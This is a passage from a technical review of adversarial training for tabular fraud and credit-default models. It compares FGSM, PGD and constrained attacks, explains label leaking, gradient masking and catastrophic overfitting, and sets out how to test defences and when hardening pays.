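| IEEE-CIS | 0.035 | 0.433 | 0.412 ± 0.033 | 0.453 ± 0.023 | +0.041 (−0.03 to 0.11) |
| Sparkov | 0.006 | 0.626 | 0.501 ± 0.033 | 0.577 ± 0.052 | +0.076 (−0.03 to 0.18) |
| European cards | 0.0017 | 0.683 | 0.598 ± 0.262 | 0.580 ± 0.225 | −0.018 (−0.58 to 0.54) |

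Only the Lending Club gain is clearly larger than the variation between seeds. The attack had pushed the ordinary network's score far below that of a random ranking, and adversarial training brought it back to slightly above the clean score. The hardened network is still a weak detector, with an average precision of 0.316 on a dataset where one loan in five defaults.

The gains on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov are plausible but uncertain. The test sets hold only about 410 frauds for IEEE-CIS and 150 for Sparkov, and the intervals for both gains include zero. A paired comparison might settle the question, because the ordinary and hardened networks used the same split of the data within each seed. Subtracting their scores seed by seed would cancel the variation from splits that were difficult for both networks. This would require the seed-level results that Zeng and colleagues logged, because it can't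 be done from the published averages.

The attack on IEEE-CIS lowered the ordinary network's PR-AUC by only 0.021, so complete robustness to it would raise the attacked score by only that much. Adversarial training raised the attacked score by 0.041. The other 0.020 must come from better ranking in general or from chance.

The European card result gives almost no evidence for or against adversarial training. The test set has about ten frauds, so moving one from the top of the ranking to the bottom changes average precision by roughly 0.1, more than five times the reported decline. The attack also changed none of the ordinary network's predicted labels on this dataset, so adversarial training had no successful evasions to prevent.

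#### What the training cost

Zeng and colleagues recommend reporting clean and attacked PR-AUC together, but their comparison of defences gives only the attacked scores. If an attack never improves a model's ranking, the adversarially trained network's clean score must be at least as high as its attacked score. On that assumption, adversarial training did not lower clean PR-AUC on Lending Club or IEEE-CIS, and lowered it by at most 0.049 (8%) on Sparkov and at most 0.103 (15%) on the European cards. The assumption usually holds, but it fails in a credit-scoring experiment described below.

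#### The alternatives in the same test

Zeng and colleagues also tried input validation, which clips any numerical value more than three standard deviations from the mean. Compared with no defence, it left the Lending Club score at 0.105 and lowered the scores on the other three datasets, including a drop from 0.501 to 0.326 on Sparkov. A change of 0.1 standard deviations rarely takes a value past the limit, so clipping leaves nearly every altered value as it is. Clipping also makes payments 3.2 and 8 standard deviations above the mean look identical, which probably removes evidence of fraud.

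Zeng and colleagues' combined model, which averages the network with logistic regression and XGBoost, scored highest on the European cards, at 0.794. On IEEE-CIS it scored 0.030, slightly worse than a random ranking. This is hard to explain, because the network alone scored 0.412 under the same protocol, and the combined model scored 0.063 even under the unconstrained Square Attack. CAPGD needs gradients, which XGBoost doesn't provide, and Zeng and colleagues do not explain how they attacked the average. Without that explanation, the 0.030 is weak evidence that combining models makes them easier to fool.

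### A better model or a more robust one?

In a December 2025 preprint, Baviskar, an independent researcher, reports all four scores for a network trained on PGD examples. Baviskar presents the method as suitable for fraud detection, but the results are for credit default.

| AUC | Clean | Under PGD | Loss from attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.735 | 0.658 | 0.077 |
| Hardened network | 0.743 | 0.666 | 0.077 |

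Adversarial training raised AUC by 0.008 on both clean and attacked data, so the attack did as much damage as before. Among 1,000 random pairs of one borrower who defaults and one who repays, the adversarially trained network ranks about eight more correctly than the ordinary network, with or without an attack. PGD still reduces the number it ranks correctly by about 77. Adversarial training recovers about a tenth of the AUC lost to the attack, nearly all of it through better ranking on clean data, although the abstract describes the recovered amount as substantial.

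Even the small overall improvement is uncertain. Baviskar gives bootstrap intervals for the ordinary network's decline under attack but none for the hardened network. Retraining the ordinary network from different random weights would show whether a difference of 0.008 is unusual. Baviskar also tried training with random noise, which might improve the clean score in the same way, but reports only that it was consistently weaker than PGD training.

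Adversarial training could also be useful if it improves detection when there is no attack. *Adversarial Training–Based Deep Imbalanced Learning* reports that its method outperformed other techniques for rare classes on seven financial datasets and was also more resilient under attack. A bank that wants better detection of rare cases would need to compare adversarial training with those techniques. If the concern is evasion, the bank needs to know how much damage attacks still do after adversarial training.

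#### When the attacked score is too good

A model's score on attacked data can also rise for a reason that would not help against a real fraudster. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, a transformer (a type of neural network) trained on FGSM examples had an AUC of 0.897 on unaltered loans and 0.952 on FGSM-altered ones. The ordinary transformer scored 0.873 on the altered loans, so the apparent gain is 0.079. An effective attack should make defaults harder to find, but the FGSM-trained model caught 84.7% of the altered defaults and only 68.4% of the unaltered ones.

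The hardened model classified 88.8% of good loans correctly in both tests, and the ordinary model classified 82.5% correctly in both, which suggests that FGSM altered only the defaults. If so, the hardened model could do well by learning to recognise traces of FGSM, because any loan with those traces would be a default. This explanation also fits its lower recall on unaltered defaults, which lack the traces.

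The part of the gain that comes from detecting traces of the alteration could disappear if a fraudster changes records in some other way. Fraud teams face the same risk if they alter only fraudulent records in training. To check for this, a team can apply random-sign changes of the same size to legitimate records and count how many the hardened model flags. If false alerts rise sharply, the model is probably detecting the alteration rather than fraud.

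### Better probabilities

Baviskar's clearest improvement is in calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed outcomes. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two across groups of records with similar predictions, weighted by group size. If a model gives 100 loans a default probability of about 30% and 22 of them default, the gap for that group is 0.08.

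PGD raised the ordinary network's ECE from 0.045 on clean data to 0.081. The hardened network's ECE under the same attack was about 0.03, lower than the ordinary network's on clean data. Baviskar does not report the hardened network's ECE on clean data. The abstract mentions minor trade-offs in calibration, which might refer to that figure.

Calibration can improve without any change in the ranking. Halving every predicted probability, for example, can greatly change ECE but leaves AUC unchanged. Better calibration alone wouldn't help a fraud team that investigates the 1,000 highest-scoring payments each day, but it could help a lender that sets interest rates from the probabilities a lot. The lender might get the same benefit more simply by fitting a correction to the ordinary network's output, which Baviskar doesn't test.

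In the preprint, Baviskar reports that PGD raised the expected loss on the loan portfolio by about 5%, from 15,071 to 15,841, and that hardening reduced it. Expected loss is the predicted probability of default multiplied by the size of the loan and the share of it that would be lost in a default. The increase is therefore a change in the model's forecast. Actual losses depend on which loans the lender approves and which borrowers repay.

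### Two student projects

Two master's projects test more attacks or defences on card and payment data. In a San José State University project, *Adversarial Machine Learning for Robust Fraud Detection in Financial Systems*, Kapdi (2026) attacked five models trained on IEEE-CIS: logistic regression, a random forest, XGBoost, a neural network and a transformer for tabular data. The ten attacks included gradient methods, searches that only query the model, and universal perturbations, which apply the same change to every record.

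Kapdi reports that performance collapsed under the attacks and that TRADES training significantly improved robustness. The abstract gives no figures for either claim, so the project supports the direction of these effects but not their size. TRADES relies on gradients, so it can't be applied directly to the random forest or XGBoost. Kapdi also built a second classifier to identify which of the ten attacks had altered a record. This could help investigators recognise a known method, but the classifier has no category for attacks outside those ten.

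Rathnayake (2025), in *Enhancing the robustness of credit card fraud detection systems against adversarial attacks*, a thesis at the University of Moratuwa, compared four defences on the European card data:

- adversarial training;
- defensive distillation, which trains a second model on the first model's probabilities;
- random noise, added to the records before testing;
- Neural Cleanse, a method for finding hidden triggers planted during training, adapted here to flag records whose predictions change sharply after small modifications.

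Adversarial training raised the random forest's accuracy from 52% to 73% against one of the attacks, zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO), which estimates gradients by querying the model. Random noise raised it to 74%, Neural Cleanse to 75% and distillation to 84%.

These differences are based on very few records. The accuracy, precision and recall that Rathnayake reports for the forest are all consistent with a test set of exactly 100 records, and at that size they imply the following counts.

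| Random forest under ZOO | Frauds in the test | Frauds caught | Honest payments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 40 | 3 | 11 of 60 |
| Defensive distillation | 40 | 36 | 12 of 60 |
| Adversarial training | 50 | 31 | 8 of 50 |
| Random noise | 50 | 35 | 11 of 50 |
| Neural Cleanse | 50 | 33 | 8 of 50 |

The results for adversarial training and random noise differ by only one record, as do those for random noise and Neural Cleanse. The number of frauds also changes between rows, so Rathnayake cannot have tested every defence on the same records. The improvement over no defence is too large to be a sampling accident, but the ranking of the defences is not reliable.

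Adversarial training had higher accuracy than random noise in six of the thesis's ten combinations of model and attack, lower accuracy in three and the same in one. The largest difference favoured noise. Against DeepFool, a gradient attack that looks for the smallest change that fools the model, logistic regression reached 94% accuracy with noise and 60% with adversarial training. The thesis is inconsistent on this result, because its discussion reports 91% for adversarial training, while its table lists that figure for distillation.

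The thesis's design limits what its results can show about deployed systems. Rathnayake balanced the classes by oversampling before splitting the data, so the training set may have contained copies or near-copies of the test frauds. The attack also seems to have altered honest payments, although real customers have no reason to alter theirs. The undefended forest wrongly flagged 11 of 60 honest payments (about 18%) under attack, compared with about 0.4% before it. Rathnayake also generated the altered records against a finished model and then retrained on them, which is a weaker defence than generating them against the model as it learns. Rathnayake concludes that none of the four defences gives complete protection, and the results support that.

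### Missed fraud and false alerts

Hardening can make a model miss more ordinary fraud, raise more false alerts, or reduce one of these errors while increasing the other. Comparing models at their default thresholds can hide which of these has happened. The transformer in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, tested on 62,599 unaltered loans, is an example. The last three rows of the table are approximate values calculated from the reported precision and recall.

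| Unaltered loans | Ordinary training | FGSM training |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.901 | 0.897 |
| Loans flagged | 18,325 | 14,044 |
| Defaults caught | 9,530 | 8,440 |
| Defaults missed | 2,800 | 3,890 |
| Good loans flagged | 8,800 | 5,600 |

The hardened model flagged 4,281 fewer loans than the original. Its recall fell from 77.3% to 68.4%, which seems a large loss for the robustness gained, while its precision rose from 52.0% to 60.1% and its accuracy from 81.5% to 84.8%. Someone who looked only at precision or accuracy might conclude that hardening had improved the model.

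A fair comparison would raise the ordinary model's threshold until it also flagged 14,044 loans. The ordinary model would then catch as many defaults as the hardened model if about a quarter of the loans it stopped flagging were defaults, and more if the share were lower. The nearly equal AUCs suggest that most of the decline in recall comes from flagging fewer loans, though AUC covers the whole ranking and can miss a difference at this number of flags.

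At these thresholds, hardening adds about 1,090 missed defaults and removes about 3,200 false flags, so it saves money only if a missed default costs less than about 2.9 times as much as a false flag. In fraud detection, a missed fraudulent payment can cost far more than a phone call to the cardholder, but false alerts also use up investigators' time and annoy customers.

If a model's probabilities are accurate, the cheapest policy is to flag a payment when its fraud probability exceeds

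cost of a false alert ÷ (cost of a false alert + cost of a missed fraud).

If a missed fraud costs nine times as much as a false alert, the threshold should be 0.1. Baviskar's printed formula mistakenly puts the cost of a missed fraud in the numerator, which would give a threshold of 0.9 and let through nearly all the fraud. The preprint's reported thresholds come from a direct search, so the error doesn't affect them.

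To compare two models fairly, a fraud team can score the same recent, unaltered payments with both and set each model's threshold to produce the number of alerts that investigators can handle. The team then uses those thresholds to measure how many ordinary and altered frauds each model catches. When fraud is rare, fixing the number of alerts almost fixes the false-positive rate, because nearly all the alerts are for honest payments.

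### When does hardening pay?

Whether hardening a model is worthwhile depends on how much fraud is evasive, meaning that the fraudster altered the record to avoid detection. A formula gives the break-even range for the hardened models of Melo and colleagues.

Let q be the evasive share of fraud, c the relative loss on ordinary fraud and s the relative loss prevented on evasive fraud. Hardening pays when

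q · s > (1 − q) · c, or q > c / (s + c).

With s = 0.30, the break-even share is about 12% (0.04 / 0.34) when c is 4% and about 19% (0.07 / 0.37) when c is 7%.

For example, suppose the ordinary model catches 42% of unaltered frauds, measured as its average recall at false-positive rates up to 1%. It catches 29.4% of evasive frauds, which is 30% fewer. The hardened model catches 39.1% of unaltered frauds, 7% fewer than the ordinary model, and 42% of evasive ones.

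| Evasive frauds out of 1,000 | Caught by ordinary model | Caught by hardened model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 420 | 391 |
| 100 | 407 | 394 |
| 189 | 396 | 396 |
| 300 | 382 | 399 |

Recall can be averaged here because both models are compared at the same false-positive rates. Honest customers don't alter their payments, so the threshold for a given false-positive rate stays the same however many fraudsters become evasive. Total recall is therefore the average of the recall on evasive fraud and the recall on other fraud, weighted by the size of each group. PR-AUC can't be averaged this way, because the precision at each threshold depends on both groups together.

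The calculation assumes that hardening restores evasive fraud to the ordinary model's clean performance. The table adds two less generous assumptions.

| Performance of the hardened model on evasive fraud | Break-even, 4% cost | Break-even, 7% cost |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the ordinary model's clean performance | 12% | 19% |
| Equal to its own clean performance | 13% | 23% |
| Half of the 30% loss recovered | 21% | 32% |

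The calculation also treats every fraud as equally costly. If evasive frauds are larger, the team should measure q as a share of the money lost instead of a share of cases. This assumes that detection doesn't otherwise vary with the amount. Partial AUC averages over a range of false-positive rates, so the answer at the team's threshold may differ. The calculation leaves out the extra computing and maintenance costs of adversarial training.

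The evasive share is the hardest input to estimate, because a fraud that the model missed may have been altered to evade it or may have looked like an ordinary purchase anyway. The share can change after deployment if fraudsters abandon the tactics that the hardened model resists. The 30% saving could be smaller against fraudsters whose costs or options differ from those in the training attacks, which would raise the break-even share.

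## Why can single-step training fail against stronger attacks?

FGSM tests each record at a single altered point. A network trained on these points learns to label them correctly but may still mislabel points closer to the original record that PGD can find. Work on image networks between 2016 and 2020 traced the problem to label leaking, gradient masking and catastrophic overfitting.

### An error that one step jumps over

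Suppose an attacker can change a fraudulent payment's standardised amount by up to 0.5, and the gradient shows that lowering the amount raises the loss. The table gives an invented network's fraud probability and loss as the amount falls.

| Change in amount | 0 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud probability | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Loss | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 1.05 | 0.43 | 0.05 |

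FGSM moves directly to −0.5 in one step, where the network assigns the payment an even higher fraud probability. PGD with steps of 0.1 brings that probability below a threshold of 0.5 after two steps. FGSM training measures the loss only at −0.5, where the loss is already close to zero, so the training does almost nothing to remove the error at −0.3.

### Label leaking

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained a large image classifier on ImageNet. When they used FGSM for both training and testing, the classifier became much more accurate on altered images than on clean ones, an effect they called label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to choose the direction of each change, and the change is regular enough for a network to recognise, so the altered image contains a clue to its label.

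This could happen with payments when a column holds whole numbers, such as a daily count. If a higher count makes fraud more likely and ε is 0.3 in the column's original units, FGSM lowers a fraud's count from 2 to 1.7 and raises a legitimate payment's count from 2 to 2.3. A network could then separate the altered records by their decimals without learning anything about fraud. Rounding the count after the attack would remove the decimals.

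Label leaking can be too rare to show up in overall accuracy. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the digit network from Goodfellow's 2014 study, counting a label as leaked if the network classified an image correctly when the attack used the true label but incorrectly when it did not. They found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images.

One recommendation is to compute the gradient from the label the model predicts, so that the alteration can reveal only that prediction and not the true label. This helps less when developers alter only fraud cases, because the model can then learn to identify fraud from any trace of alteration. This may have happened with the FGSM-trained credit model.

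Single-step training can fail against stronger attacks even without label leaking. Kurakin and colleagues also trained a network with a one-step attack that doesn't use the true label. With a budget of 16 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, training raised accuracy under that attack from 29.5% to 73.9%. When the same attack was run in many small steps, accuracy was 0.7% for the ordinary network and 1.5% for the adversarially trained one.

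### Gradient masking

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained this failure by pointing out that single-step training has two very different solutions. In the intended one, no permitted change produces a high loss. In the other,

L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ≪ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y),

which means that harmful changes still exist but the gradient no longer leads to them. Both solutions give the same low training loss. Researchers call the second one gradient masking.

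In a test of the network that Kurakin's group had hardened, a one-step attack reached only 7% of the loss that a multi-step attack found, compared with 19% on an ordinary network. The hardened network's loss curved so sharply around the images that the gradient at the original image was a poor guide to the loss further away. The loss was not flat around the images, since the hardened network's gradients were larger on average than the ordinary network's.

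Two other attacks exposed the weakness. The first used changes computed on a separate, undefended network and gave the hardened network an error rate of 36.3%, compared with 26.6% for the one-step attack on its own gradients. Full access to a model should not make an attacker less successful, so this pattern is a warning sign. The second attack added a small random step before the gradient step, to move away from the distorted area around the image, and raised the error rate to 64.8%.

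The payment example shows why the starting point matters. Suppose a tiny ripple in the loss makes the gradient at the original amount point towards larger amounts, even though they lower the loss. FGSM then raises the amount by 0.5, which makes the fraud easier to detect. PGD with steps of 0.1 moves up once, but the gradient there points down, so it returns to the start and repeats the cycle. If PGD starts at −0.1 instead, it is outside the ripple and reaches the loss peak at −0.3.

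Tramèr and colleagues addressed this by generating some of the adversarial training examples using other networks with fixed parameters, so the network being trained could not weaken those examples by distorting its own gradients. For one network design, this reduced the highest error rate under transferred attacks from 40.8% to 33.4%. The networks remained vulnerable to multi-step attacks that used their own gradients, so the method mainly protects against attackers who lack access to the model and use a surrogate instead.

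### Catastrophic overfitting

Gradient masking can appear suddenly. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found that networks trained with FGSM often become reasonably robust at first, then lose all of that robustness within a couple of epochs (passes through the training data). They named this catastrophic overfitting. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with ε = 8/255.

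| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.1% | 38.9% | 8 |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 1.25ε | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 2ε | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |

Clean accuracy can't be used to detect the failure, since the two networks with no robustness have the highest clean accuracy among those trained with FGSM. FGSM accuracy is actively misleading because it can rise when robustness to stronger attacks is lost. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked a similar network through training. Around the 23rd epoch, its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

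Wong and colleagues detect the collapse by running a five-step PGD attack on one training batch after each epoch, and they stop training when accuracy suddenly drops. A fraud team would need to run this check on a batch of frauds.

### Random starts and gradient alignment

A random start changes the single-step attack in two ways. The attacker first draws a random change η within the budget, then computes the gradient at x + η and takes a step of size α:

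δ = Π_ε( η + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y)) ).

Wong's team thought this worked because it gave the network more varied examples, with changes throughout the permitted range instead of only at its limits. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested that explanation by forcing every change in the PGD training examples to the limits. Accuracy under attack was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so variety was not essential.

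"Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training" argues that the random start helps mainly by making the perturbation smaller. With α = 1.25ε, the typical change per feature is about 0.89ε, and a linear approximation of the loss is more accurate over a shorter distance. FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start reached 45.4% accuracy under attack, compared with 45.6% for the random-start version with ε = 8/255, both with early stopping.

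*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers another explanation, that random starts help a network recover after it begins to collapse. In its experiment, plain FGSM training stayed robust despite several collapses when the researchers switched to PGD for a few batches each time. Under either explanation, a random start offers limited protection. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, it raised the largest budget at which training succeeded from 6/255 to 9/255, but accuracy under PGD was zero at 10/255. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start delayed the collapse from the 20th epoch to the 70th.

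Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own remedy targets the gradient's direction. They define gradient alignment as the average cosine of the angle between the gradient at a record and the gradient at a random point nearby:

alignment = E[ cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) ) ].

If the two gradients are (0.3, −0.4) and (0.4, −0.3), their cosine is 0.96 and a single step is likely to work well. If the second is instead (0.4, 0.3), the cosine is zero and the first gradient gives little information about the loss at the nearby point. During the collapse at epoch 23, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05.

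Logistic regression can't suffer this collapse, because its gradient is a multiple of the same weights everywhere, which keeps its alignment at 1. The researchers reproduced the collapse in an image network with just one layer of four filters, so small size alone doesn't protect the neural networks common in fraud research.

The remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty proportional to 1 − alignment to the training loss. It prevented the collapse at every budget tested on CIFAR-10, and in runs of up to 200 epochs, but training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM. If FGSM training takes two gradient computations per record, GradAlign takes roughly as long as PGD training with five steps, so it loses much of FGSM's speed advantage.

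### Where fast training stands in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have proposed many other remedies but don't agree on the cause. *SORA* (2026) groups the remedies by strategy, such as adding noise or adapting the step size during training. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) focuses on training examples whose loss falls after the attack, like the payment at −0.5 in the table above. A few of these examples appear before the collapse, and penalising them prevented the collapse in the experiments. Counting them would also give a fraud team an early warning that takes little computation.

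Other recent explanations of the collapse differ widely. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor, in which a network learns a fixed response to a trigger, and describes fast training as still susceptible to the collapse. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) links it to the loss of features that several classes share, which is hard to apply to a fraud model with only two classes. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes it to drift in the network's weights.

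This work concerns images, so it doesn't show how often the collapse would occur on transaction tables or at what budget. PGD is the safer default for a team that alters only frauds, since the extra steps then add little computation. But Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that PGD training with only two steps also collapsed at larger budgets.

### How to test a defence

A test should use a stronger attack than training did. Wong's team used 50 PGD steps from each of ten random starts. On ImageNet with ε = 4/255, going from one start to ten lowered their network's accuracy only from 30.28% to 30.18%, which suggests that more restarts would have found little. A gradient-free attack is still necessary, because masked gradients can make PGD fail from every starting point.

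| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The model detects FGSM-altered frauds better than unaltered ones | Label leaking or another trace of the alteration |
| Detection is high under FGSM and near zero under PGD | Catastrophic overfitting |
| A transferred or gradient-free attack beats white-box PGD | Gradient masking, or rules that gradient steps keep breaking |
| More steps or restarts keep lowering detection | The original search was too short |
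| Detection levels off above zero as the budget grows | Vanishing gradients, or fixed columns that still reveal the fraud |
| Detection rises as the budget grows | The search is missing changes it could have made |
| None of these tests makes much difference | The gain is probably real for the permitted changes |

An attack with an unlimited budget should reduce an image classifier's accuracy to zero, because it can replace the whole picture. On tabular data, a fraudster who controls only the amount and the hour may never evade the model, even with an unlimited budget. To check that the attack software works, developers can first let it change every column without feasibility rules, then repeat the test with the real restrictions.

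The last part of the evaluation is an adaptive attack, which is designed around the defence. Tramèr's random step is an early example, since the researchers chose it after seeing how the hardened network's loss curved. If a fraud model rounds its inputs, ordinary PGD may fail only because rounding has a zero gradient. An adaptive attack would ignore the rounding when computing the gradient but include it when scoring the result.

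Such attacks have overturned many published claims. Wong and colleagues cite *Obfuscated gradients give a false sense of security* (2018), by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, among the studies that defeated many proposed defences. Simonetto and colleagues cite *On adaptive attacks to adversarial example defenses* (2020), by Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry, to support treating PGD-based adversarial training as the only reliable defence, an endorsement that doesn't extend to single-step training.

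### Stronger attacks on tabular networks

On tabular data, a weak attack can make even an undefended network look robust. Simonetto's group had earlier helped develop CPGD, a version of PGD that tries to raise

L(θ, x, y) − Σⱼ penaltyⱼ(x),

where each penalty measures how far the record is from satisfying one rule. If a borrower's record lists 12 open accounts and 10 accounts in total, the penalty for that rule is 2. The attack can trade a broken rule for a higher loss, so its final record may be invalid.

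CPGD did not lower the accuracy of any of the five networks on Lending Club loans. Its fixed schedule of shrinking steps may be part of the reason. Under the published formula, the sizes of the ten steps used in the comparison add up to only about 0.11ε. The actual distance also depends on the size of the gradient, but the attack may have stopped far short of its budget.

CAPGD keeps the penalties and repairs the record after each step. It starts with a step size of 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the objective, or if the best value has stopped improving. It carries over part of the previous movement, and runs from both the original record and a random start. In these tests, the budget limited the overall length of the change to 0.5 instead of capping the change to each feature separately.

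Across four datasets and five network designs, CAPGD succeeded on 6,597 records where neither CPGD nor LowProFool did. It also succeeded on all 132 records where CPGD did and all three where LowProFool did. The adaptive step size made a large difference in some cases. Without it, one network's accuracy under attack on hospital data was 42.3% instead of 10.2%.

The Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) runs CAPGD first, then tries MOEVA, a gradient-free evolutionary search, on any record that CAPGD could not alter successfully. Each attack succeeds on some records where the other fails. In a comparison that also included a third attack, only CAPGD succeeded on 477 records and only MOEVA succeeded on 953. Running the faster attack first also saves time. On one Lending Club network, CAA took 10 seconds, while MOEVA took 50.

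Even CAA can stop too early. On botnet traffic, a network called RLN was still 94.0% accurate after 100 generations of MOEVA's search. With 200 generations, accuracy fell below 40%, and with 1,000 it reached zero. Raising the gradient steps from 10 to 100 made no difference on this dataset, so a tester who extended only the gradient attack would have wrongly concluded that RLN was robust.

A larger budget can expose the same problem. On Lending Club, the STG network's accuracy fell from 53.6% to 38.5% when the budget rose from 0.5 to 1, then climbed to 48.9% at a budget of 5. Every change allowed at 1 is also allowed at 5, so accuracy must have risen because the search missed attacks at 5 that it had found at 1.

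#### Results after adversarial training

Simonetto and colleagues then trained the same five designs on PGD examples and attacked them with CAA. None of their datasets covers payment fraud, but Lending Club is the closest. Accuracy here means the share of bad loans the network catches.

| Network | Ordinary: clean | Ordinary: under CAA | Hardened: clean | Hardened: under CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
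| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 7.9% | 73.9% | 70.3% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 0.0% | 69.5% | 63.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 2.4% | 65.5% | 10.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 53.6% | 15.6% | 12.1% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Adversarial training worked well for TabTransformer and RLN, even against an attack much stronger than plain PGD. VIME kept nearly all of its clean performance but gained only eight percentage points under attack. A tester could compare VIME's results under PGD with its results under MOEVA alone to tell whether it had masked gradients or failed to learn from the PGD examples.

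The hardened TabNet caught no bad loans, and the hardened STG caught few. The difference between their clean and attacked performance is small, so anyone who looked only at that difference would rate both networks as highly robust. Mądry's smallest digit networks failed in a similar way when PGD examples were too hard for them to fit.

The successes also need a check on false alarms. TabTransformer's detection rate on clean data rose by 4.4 points, but accuracy on bad loans alone can't distinguish better ranking from a greater tendency to flag loans.

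## Does training on impossible records protect against possible ones?

PGD often generates records that no fraudster could submit, such as one whose card type is nine-tenths Visa. Some researchers argue that training on these records is enough, because a model that withstands every small change also withstands the valid ones. Others have trained models on impossible records and found that the models were as easy to fool with valid records as before.

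The question matters because valid examples can take much longer to generate than impossible ones. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) timed both in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. For botnet traffic (network traffic from hijacked computers), PGD took 0.12 seconds per example, and an attack that obeyed the rules of network traffic took 0.95 seconds. For malware, PGD took 0.002 seconds, while the realistic attack took 45 seconds because it had to alter a program and run it in an isolated environment to check that it still worked.

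Keeping payment and loan records valid usually takes relatively little computation. Recomputing an instalment or resetting a one-hot block takes only a few operations. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) reports that keeping records valid added little to the running time of two query-based attacks. When Ben-Tov and colleagues gave PGD access to rules mined from phishing data, the share of its examples that were both valid and successful rose from 3.3% to 67.1%. Writing the rules and recomputing features that depend on a long payment history would probably take a fraud team more work.

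### When a larger set covers a smaller one

Let S be the changes allowed in training and F the valid changes that a fraudster can make. If every change in F is also in S, then

max_{δ ∈ F} L(θ, x + δ, y) ≤ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y).

If F lies inside S, an attacker restricted to F has no extra options, so the worst loss over F can't exceed the worst loss over S. Training that makes the worst loss over S small therefore makes the worst loss over F small too. For this to hold, training must have succeeded throughout S, including at points that PGD missed.

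Real changes to a payment often lie outside S. If training lets each column move by up to 0.1, switching from Visa to Mastercard exceeds the limit tenfold, because it changes two one-hot columns by 1 each. A fraudster who halves the example payment of 539 changes only one raw field, but the amount moves by 1.08 standard deviations, which would exceed even an ε of 0.5.

A model may still resist a change outside S. With ε = 0.5, the worst permitted change lowers the example logistic regression's raw score by 1.20. Halving the amount lowers it by only 0.97 if the other features stay the same. A version of this model that flags the payment under the worst change in S therefore also flags it at half the amount. The fraudster would have to cut the payment below about 205 to lower the score by more than the training attack does. This reasoning doesn't carry over to a neural network, whose score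 can hold steady under small changes to every feature and still shift sharply under a large change to one.

### The case for unconstrained training

Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, conclude that training on unconstrained examples is sufficient to protect against valid ones. They trained three network designs on phishing, loan and botnet data, once normally and once on PGD examples generated without enforcing the data's rules. They then attacked the networks with an early version of CAA, counting only valid records as successes. The table gives accuracy on the class an attacker would want to disguise.

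| Dataset | Network | Ordinary, attacked | PGD-trained, clean | PGD-trained, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | TabTransformer | 13.5% | 74.5% | 70.8% |
| | RLN | 0.1% | 70.7% | 66.1% |
| | VIME | 6.6% | 65.4% | 14.7% |
| Phishing | TabTransformer | 8.8% | 93.9% | 56.7% |
| | RLN | 12.3% | 95.2% | 56.2% |
| | VIME | 49.2% | 93.4% | 69.7% |
| Botnet | TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
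| | RLN | 94.0% | 97.3% | 97.1% |
| | VIME | 40.8% | 95.1% | 94.0% |

Some of these gains are very large, but "sufficient" is too strong, because VIME still missed most of the attacked bad loans and all three phishing networks lost more than 20 points under attack. Quadrupling the search budget of MOEVA, the evolutionary part of CAA, lowered RLN's accuracy on phishing from 56.3% to 40.3%, but made almost no difference to the hardened RLN and TabTransformer on loans.

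The experiment also included no networks trained on valid examples, so it can't show whether the remaining weakness on phishing comes from the impossible training records or from the difficulty of the task.

The results also don't follow from the inequality above. The training budget was 4/255, or about 0.016, while the test attack could make changes with a total length of up to 0.5. If the training budget applied to each feature, as in Mądry's method, the longest possible change across the 47 Lending Club columns was about 0.016 × √47 = 0.11. The test attack could go more than four times as far, or move a single feature about 32 times as far as training did. TabTransformer and RLN therefore resisted many changes well outside the trained set, which is encouraging but not guaranteed.

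The test also left out complete category switches if the one-hot columns kept their values of 0 and 1. Such a switch has a length of √2, or about 1.41, which exceeds the budget of 0.5. In that case, we could learn little from the result about a fraudster who uses a different type of card.

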